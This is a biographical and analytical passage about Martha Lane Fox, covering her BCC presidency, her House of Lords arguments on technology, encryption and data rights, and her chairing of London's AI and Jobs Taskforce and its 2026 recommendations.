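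A chancellor in Britain is a figurehead. The Open University's chancellor is unpaid, presides at degree ceremonies and promotes the university, but takes no direct part in running it, according to the university's *University officers*. The vice-chancellor runs it. Lane Fox's contribution was therefore to celebrate graduates and lend the university her name and contacts, and she deserves neither credit nor blame for how it was managed. The vice-chancellor, Peter Horrocks, resigned in 2018 after a dispute with staff over planned cuts, for which Lane Fox had no formal responsibility.

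It is unclear when Lane Fox left her post as chancellor of the Open University (OU). In *Help choose the OU's next Chancellor*, the OU Students Association announced that she would step down "at the end of December" after 12 years. It asked for nominations by Sunday 10 August, which fits 2025, but other accounts put her departure in 2026.

### President of the British Chambers of Commerce

Representatives of the local chambers elected Lane Fox president of the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) on 12 October 2022, and she started at once, according to Lincs Chamber's *Baroness Martha Lane-Fox CBE elected President of the British Chambers of Commerce*. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter 15 days later. The BCC then had 53 accredited chambers in the UK, representing businesses that employed almost six million people.

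The president of the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) is its ambassador, while the director general runs it. The BCC's *President Recruitment Pack 2022* (2022) describes the president as an unpaid non-executive director who chairs the assembly of local chambers, speaks to ministers and the media, and gives guidance on policy. The president should "stand back from the day-to-day running", which Shevaun Haviland, the director general, handled with her executive team. Sarah Howard chaired the board. So Haviland's staff did most of the work on the BCC's research and campaigns in these years, though Lane Fox helped to present them.

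The recruitment pack offered at most two terms of one year each, but Lane Fox served for just over three years. British Chambers of Commerce's *Andy Haldane CBE Elected BCC President* gives her last day as 31 December 2026. The year must be a mistake for 2025, because Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, was due to succeed her on 1 February 2026. City AM's *Andy Haldane elected president of British Chambers of Commerce* also gives the end of 2025 as her leaving date. She appears as a former president in the *BCC AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), to which she contributed a chapter that November.

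### Why British firms fail to grow

Lane Fox set out her views on business most fully in the Lords on 13 June 2025, in a debate on a committee report about AI and creative technology companies. The committee feared that Britain was becoming an "incubator economy", good at starting companies but bad at keeping them as they grow. She thought the problem went well beyond technology. In Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho debates involving the Northern Ireland Office*, she says that only 2 per cent of UK firms reach a turnover of more than £1 million over three years, and that the proportion of firms expanding their workforce fell by 40 per cent between 2012 and 2022. She also said that many firms outside the fastest-growing sectors were slow to adopt new technology, and blamed patchy broadband and a lack of digital skills.

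Her first remedy was government procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. She valued it at £400 billion a year and called it a tenth of the economy, though that sum is closer to a seventh. She welcomed the new Procurement Act, which she said would cut red tape, require prompt payment and let councils reserve contracts for local suppliers. She also wanted ambitious targets for the share of work that goes to growing British companies.

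She drew her evidence from her own experience and contacts. As a director of Multiverse, she had found government contracts "a hell of bureaucracy". The day before the debate, an entrepreneur had complained to her that the NHS had chosen a much more expensive American supplier because that supplier already worked there. She admitted she did not know the details of that case.

She asked how the Act was working and what a company could do if it felt the new rules were not working for it. Jones (2025), the minister responsible for the digital economy, replied on 24 June that the Act had come into force only in February and it was too early to assess it fully. The minister described a new hub to help departments buy from innovative firms and a single website for public contracts, but did not say what such a company could do.

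Lane Fox also wanted more firms to expand abroad. Only 10 per cent of British businesses export, she said, compared with over 60 per cent of the BCC's members. Members' views are therefore a poor guide to the average British firm. She called Brexit "the elephant in the room". She said businesses had noticed better relations with the EU, but leaving the digital single market, the EU's effort to remove national barriers to online trade, had made it much harder for technology companies to grow.

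Finally, she blamed British business culture, which the committee had not discussed. She cited Bank of England research that found 77 per cent of businesses would rather not grow than take on new financing. She wanted the country to celebrate successful companies, including what they did for their communities, instead of viewing them with suspicion.

Culture may be part of the explanation, but a firm can also have good reasons to avoid borrowing, and the Bank's interest rate was 4.25 per cent that month. Her closing story suggests a different problem, a lack of investors in Britain. A surgeon she knew was eager to grow and to take other people's money, but after 20 meetings in Britain he had been promised £100,000 for his robotics invention. He then went to Florida and raised £100 million in two meetings.

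## What has she argued in the House of Lords and about AI?

In the Lords, Lane Fox has mostly argued that people in power need to understand technology before they buy it or make laws about it. She became a crossbencher in March 2013, according to Thames Valley Chamber's *Baroness Martha Lane-Fox CBE* (2024). In January 2014 she secured a debate to mark 25 years of the world wide web, and warned that the country was "sleepwalking" into assuming the web would stay as it was.

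In 2017 she joined the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. The following year it reported a shortage of cyber security specialists in the organisations that run essential services, and criticised the government for a lack of urgency. In 2020 she became chair of the Lords COVID-19 Committee, which looked at the long-term effects of the pandemic. After an inquiry she led, the committee concluded in its first report, in 2021, that people would now live partly online and partly offline, and that the government needed a strategy for this "hybrid" world.

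### Security and encryption

In January 2015 four peers tried to revive the "snoopers' charter", a plan to widen the state's access to records of people's communications, by adding it to a counter-terrorism bill. Lane-Fox opposed them, citing a poll in which only 2 per cent of people trusted the government with their data. She argued that heavier surveillance would push more people towards encrypted services and the dark web, where the security services could see even less.

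She took a similar position in July 2017, after a series of terrorist attacks in Britain. She opposed a "back door" into encryption, and called blaming social media for extremism "politically convenient and intellectually lazy". She declared that she was a director of Twitter by then. She told peers that an algorithm that was 90 per cent accurate at finding inappropriate content might wrongly remove 50 million tweets. That is about a tenth of what people posted on Twitter in a day, so she was assuming that the filter would remove one harmless tweet in ten. A company can avoid much of this wrongful removal by removing only the clearest cases or by having staff check the rest. She also said that the big companies had been too slow to see how serious the problem was, and that governments should make no apologies for them.

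### Two debates in 2017

On 7 September 2017 she opened her own debate on digital understanding, the idea Doteveryone was promoting. By then 91 per cent of people in Britain could use the internet. But she said in the speech (which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Public Service Broadcasting Online*, 2020) that only half of internet users could tell search results from adverts. About two-thirds could shop and bank online, and a third of those made no checks before entering personal or financial details.

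She thought digital skills were easier to teach than understanding, because a course can show someone how to download an app, whereas understanding takes a lifetime and differs from person to person. That also makes understanding an awkward goal for a government, because officials have no agreed way to measure it as they can count people who have never been online, which they did for Race Online.

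Her proposals were mild compared with her criticism. She said a handful of companies controlled the money and power online, and that users had helped them by sharing outrage and choosing convenience. She suggested a formal network of public organisations that already taught digital understanding, and a national charter that might lead to a "Geneva Convention for the web". Neither would have forced companies to change. She was tougher on politicians, arguing that a minister who did not understand how technology affected her brief was as unacceptable as one who did not understand her budget. Peers agreed the motion, but it only asked the House to "take note" of the subject and did not commit the government to any action.

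Five weeks later, she made a much more specific demand, that the Data Protection Bill let consumer groups complain on their own initiative, without an individual claimant. The bill accompanied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets a group complain on behalf of someone who has asked it to. Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows countries to remove the need for such a request, but the government had left that option out of the bill.

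Lane Fox argued that few people know which organisations hold their data, so few can tell when one of them has broken the law. She said many breaches would go unchallenged if the system waited for victims to come forward. Groups such as Citizens Advice and Which? could already act alone under other consumer laws, and she saw no good reason to treat data differently. She also doubted that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, could challenge these breaches itself, because it wanted 200 more staff and paid far less than private companies.

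The main objection is that a group might pursue a case that the people concerned do not want. That is a reason to limit the power rather than omit it, since they often do not know that there is a case. Her argument also went against her interests as a Twitter director, because a social network was an obvious target for such complaints. Parliament passed the Act in 2018 without the power, and after a review ministers decided in 2021 to leave the law unchanged.

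### Guardrails, procurement and the digital centre

Lane Fox spoke about generative AI, which produces text, images and voices, in a debate on fraud on 30 June 2023. She had been away from the House for months, partly in hospital, where other patients had told her how anxious online scams made them. Peers were debating a committee report published in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. She thought the committee would already have much more to say about AI, because fraudsters could now create convincing synthetic people in large numbers.

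She agreed with the committee that AI could help to find fraud in large data sets, but wanted "boundaries and guardrails" on the use of the newest systems. She called the need for them extremely urgent but did not say what they should be. She admitted that she could not offer a solution to the wider problem of keeping up with AI. She was more concrete about small firms, which she wanted the government to treat as a special case. An insurance company in Doncaster had told her that someone was ringing people in its name, and that local law enforcement had not helped.

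On 13 December 2024, Lane Fox spoke about a bill proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, to make public bodies assess automated decision systems before using them and be open about how they work. In her speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*, she called what lay behind the government's AI plans "truly a horror show". Civil servants thought internal instructions were enough and did not want a law. She said she had some sympathy with them, but more with the bill.

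She then gave three warnings:

- **Procurement.** Officials lacked the skills to buy technology well, and their deals with suppliers were poor. When the Government Digital Service (GDS) began, procurement was its fifth priority, and it never got that far.
- **Bureaucracy.** Canada had tried to regulate public algorithms and, as she understood it, had found the work slow and expensive.
- **Skills.** The civil service would need an enormous amount of training over the next decade.

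These warnings complicate her support for the bill. Officials who cannot judge an AI system when they buy it will struggle to assess its risks, and may fill in the forms without a real assessment. But their lack of expertise is also a reason for more openness, because outsiders can then find the mistakes that officials miss.

The Labour government elected that July was bringing its scattered digital teams into a new "digital centre", and Lane Fox told the Lords that she chaired its design panel. A government blog post from the day before, Lane Fox (2024), *Ambitious and future-thinking*, describes her as co-chair of the centre's advisory board. As in 2010, her role was to advise while others did the building. In January 2025 the government published its plan for the centre and merged several digital and AI teams into a larger GDS.

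### The London AI and Jobs Taskforce

Lane Fox then wrote about how AI affects ordinary work. In *The Price of initiative just collapsed*, an essay that seems to date from early 2026, she described using AI to build a seating-plan app in thirty minutes on her iPad, although she is not a developer. She expected quick experiments like this to let many more people act on their ideas. She also expected those who started first to pull ahead, and junior jobs to disappear as AI took over the work that had trained beginners.

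She proposed supervised AI tools in libraries and job centres, a public dashboard of the tasks being automated, and lessons in which pupils make things with AI. She also wanted the public to share any savings when AI makes public contracts cheaper. She wrote that the task was to help more people use and shape AI, "not to restrain the technology".

On 28 April 2026 Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, named her chair of his taskforce on AI and work (Mayor of London's *Mayor announces tech pioneer Baroness Lane-Fox as Chair* (2026)), which gave her a chance to pursue some of these ideas. He had announced the taskforce in his annual Mansion House speech, where he warned of mass unemployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action*.

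Her deputy was Anna Thomas, co-founder of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation. The other members were:

- John Amaechi, an organisational psychologist
- Angie Ma, co-founder of the AI company Faculty
- Caroline Al-Beyerty, finance chief of the City of London Corporation
- Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI
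- Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress
- Sara Gorton of the union UNISON

The taskforce had three months. City Hall officials consulted 182 people from 144 organisations, surveyed 1,227 people and held a one-day workshop with 43 Londoners. City Hall allowed up to £70,000 for the survey and workshop, according to the Greater London Authority's *ADD2853 London AI and Jobs Taskforce Londoner engagement*. IFOW surveyed employers and studied three parts of the economy in detail.

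### Who is exposed, and who can adapt

City Hall's economists measured exposure by using International Labour Organization scores to estimate how far generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then counting the Londoners who work in it. IFOW added a measure of how well people in each occupation could cope with change, based on their financial cushion, how far their skills would transfer, the supply of alternative jobs nearby, and the age of the workforce. GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) gives the results.

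| Group of London workers | Number | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate a significant share of their tasks | 2.4 million (46%) | Exposure |
| AI could do most of their tasks | 313,000 | Exposure |
| Higher exposure and lower capacity to adapt | About 600,000 | Exposure and capacity |

The 600,000 are mainly clerical and administrative workers, are disproportionately women, and tend to earn less than the London median. The figure is not a forecast of job losses. It is also not a quarter of the 2.4 million, because IFOW used a different threshold for "higher exposure". IFOW put just over half of London's jobs in a separate group with relatively high exposure and an above-average capacity to adapt, and that group alone is larger than 2.4 million.

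Both measures score occupations, so a secretary with large savings counts the same as one with none. The count of the most exposed workers is based on what AI could do in 2024 and 2025. Lane Fox had written that the technology was making step changes every few weeks. If she was right, the count was already too low when the taskforce reported.

The evidence on junior jobs was mixed. The people City Hall consulted worried about these jobs more than anything else, and some described firms that quietly stopped recruiting instead of making staff redundant. But IFOW's survey found that entry-level hiring was broadly stable, with no clear link between using AI and hiring fewer juniors. Among firms that reported a change, more had created entry-level roles than had removed them. IFOW saw a greater danger that juniors would learn less once hired, if AI takes over the drafting and research they used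 to learn from.

### The recommendations and the £30 million

The taskforce reported on 21 July 2026, and Khan accepted its three main recommendations the same day:

- **An AI Early Action System** would combine official statistics with information from employers and local areas, to spot changes in work before they become a crisis.
- **An AI at Work Partnership** would bring employers, workers, unions and educators together to redesign jobs around AI.
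- **A Future Ready Guarantee** would help young Londoners show employers skills such as judgement and communication. In spite of its name, it does not guarantee a job.

The first is close to the dashboard in Lane Fox's essay. The taskforce also wanted national government to give London more control over spending on skills, test incentives for employers who help staff through the change, and let the city keep some of the public money saved when people find work.

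Khan's "£30m investment" includes £12 million that he had announced a month earlier to help small and medium-sized businesses use AI, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026). Most of the other £18 million continues existing programmes. A scheme for young people out of work and education gets £10.5 million over two years, about £1,750 for each of the 6,000 it should reach, and careers advice in schools and colleges gets £7.3 million. The £30 million is not the budget for the three recommendations, and the announcement gives no cost for them.

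Most of the money also does not go to the people the research identified as most vulnerable. A clerical worker in her forties is too old for the youth schemes, and helping her employer adopt AI may not help her. Khan promised to expand AI training for Londoners, which could help her, but this is not one of the two largest items of new spending.

### Criticism and progress

The taskforce's job was to examine near-term effects, and GLA Economics acknowledges that employment law, welfare and tax lay beyond the taskforce's remit or London's powers. These limits matter most for the AI at Work Partnership. In City Hall's survey, 44 per cent of employees said their employer had not consulted them before making decisions about AI. The taskforce proposed that employers commit to involving staff, but the Mayor cannot force them to.

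BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, had raised the "critical 'who pays' question" about retraining. The taskforce expected employers to invest and asked ministers to test incentives, so it did not settle how the cost would be divided. BusinessLDN still welcomed the final report, and *Mayor right to recognise that London is at sharp end* praised the focus on skills and better data.

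The taskforce also had ties to some organisations with an interest in its work. Thomas's institute supplied much of the research, although IFOW's *AI and Jobs Taskforce* describes the institute as independent. Lane Fox was a director of Multiverse, a training company that could gain if London spent more on skills. Amaechi's *The Performance Case for Being Human* praised her leadership and the report's central idea that a city can shape how AI affects work, but he was a taskforce member and had helped produce the report.

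By November there was some progress. According to Wright (2026) in *Can London get the best of AI*, Natan Doron, Khan's policy chief, told a conference that City Hall would launch an early-warning dashboard in the New Year and had begun work on new routes into finance jobs. Unemployment among Londoners aged 16 to 24 was then just under 25 per cent, a nine-year high.

Members of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the Mayor, heard that young Londoners were "highly exposed" to the risk of AI taking jobs (Jaffer, 2026, *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs*). They also heard that entry-level vacancies had fallen but that AI's effect on jobs was uncertain (Cracknell, 2026, *Impact of AI on London job opportunities 'uncertain'*). The dashboard can show quickly that vacancies are falling, but it will be much harder to tell whether AI or a weak economy is the cause.

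### The Cambridge lecture

On 26 November 2026 Lane Fox gave a public lecture at Cambridge, "We're all going to die! (Or are we?)". She expected the next 50 years to be more complicated than either optimists or pessimists about AI predict, according to a summary by the organiser, the Bennett School of Public Policy (*Annual Public Policy Lecture*, 2026). She also published an edited text, *Time to write our own rules*.

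Much of her argument concerned what Britain can do about a technology that other countries lead. She thought Britain was unlikely to determine the course of the most advanced AI but could still have influence. Verity Harding and her colleagues at Cambridge had divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and found that Britain had a position in 41 of them. Lane Fox wanted the country to build on these, as Japan has with its specialist materials for computer chips, so that other countries would depend on Britain as Britain depends on them. This is a more realistic aim than self-sufficiency. However, Japan has influence because its materials are hard to replace, and Britain's position in 41 elements gives it much less influence if customers can easily go elsewhere.

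That summer, she had also contributed to a collection of essays on the dangers of a race for AI dominance. Saran (2026) covered the collection in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

On the question in her title, Lane Fox treated claims that AI will cause human extinction as a pitch to investors. Those claims could still be true, even though AI companies may well benefit when people believe their products are that powerful. She took the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously and called for independent audit. Her Lords speeches on AI in 2023 and 2024 had dealt with fraud and public services and had not mentioned extinction.

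Independent auditors could tell the public much more than companies choose to reveal. But if they found a system that its makers could not control, somebody would need the power to stop the company from using it. That would be a form of restraint, and she had said in her essay that restraint was not the task.
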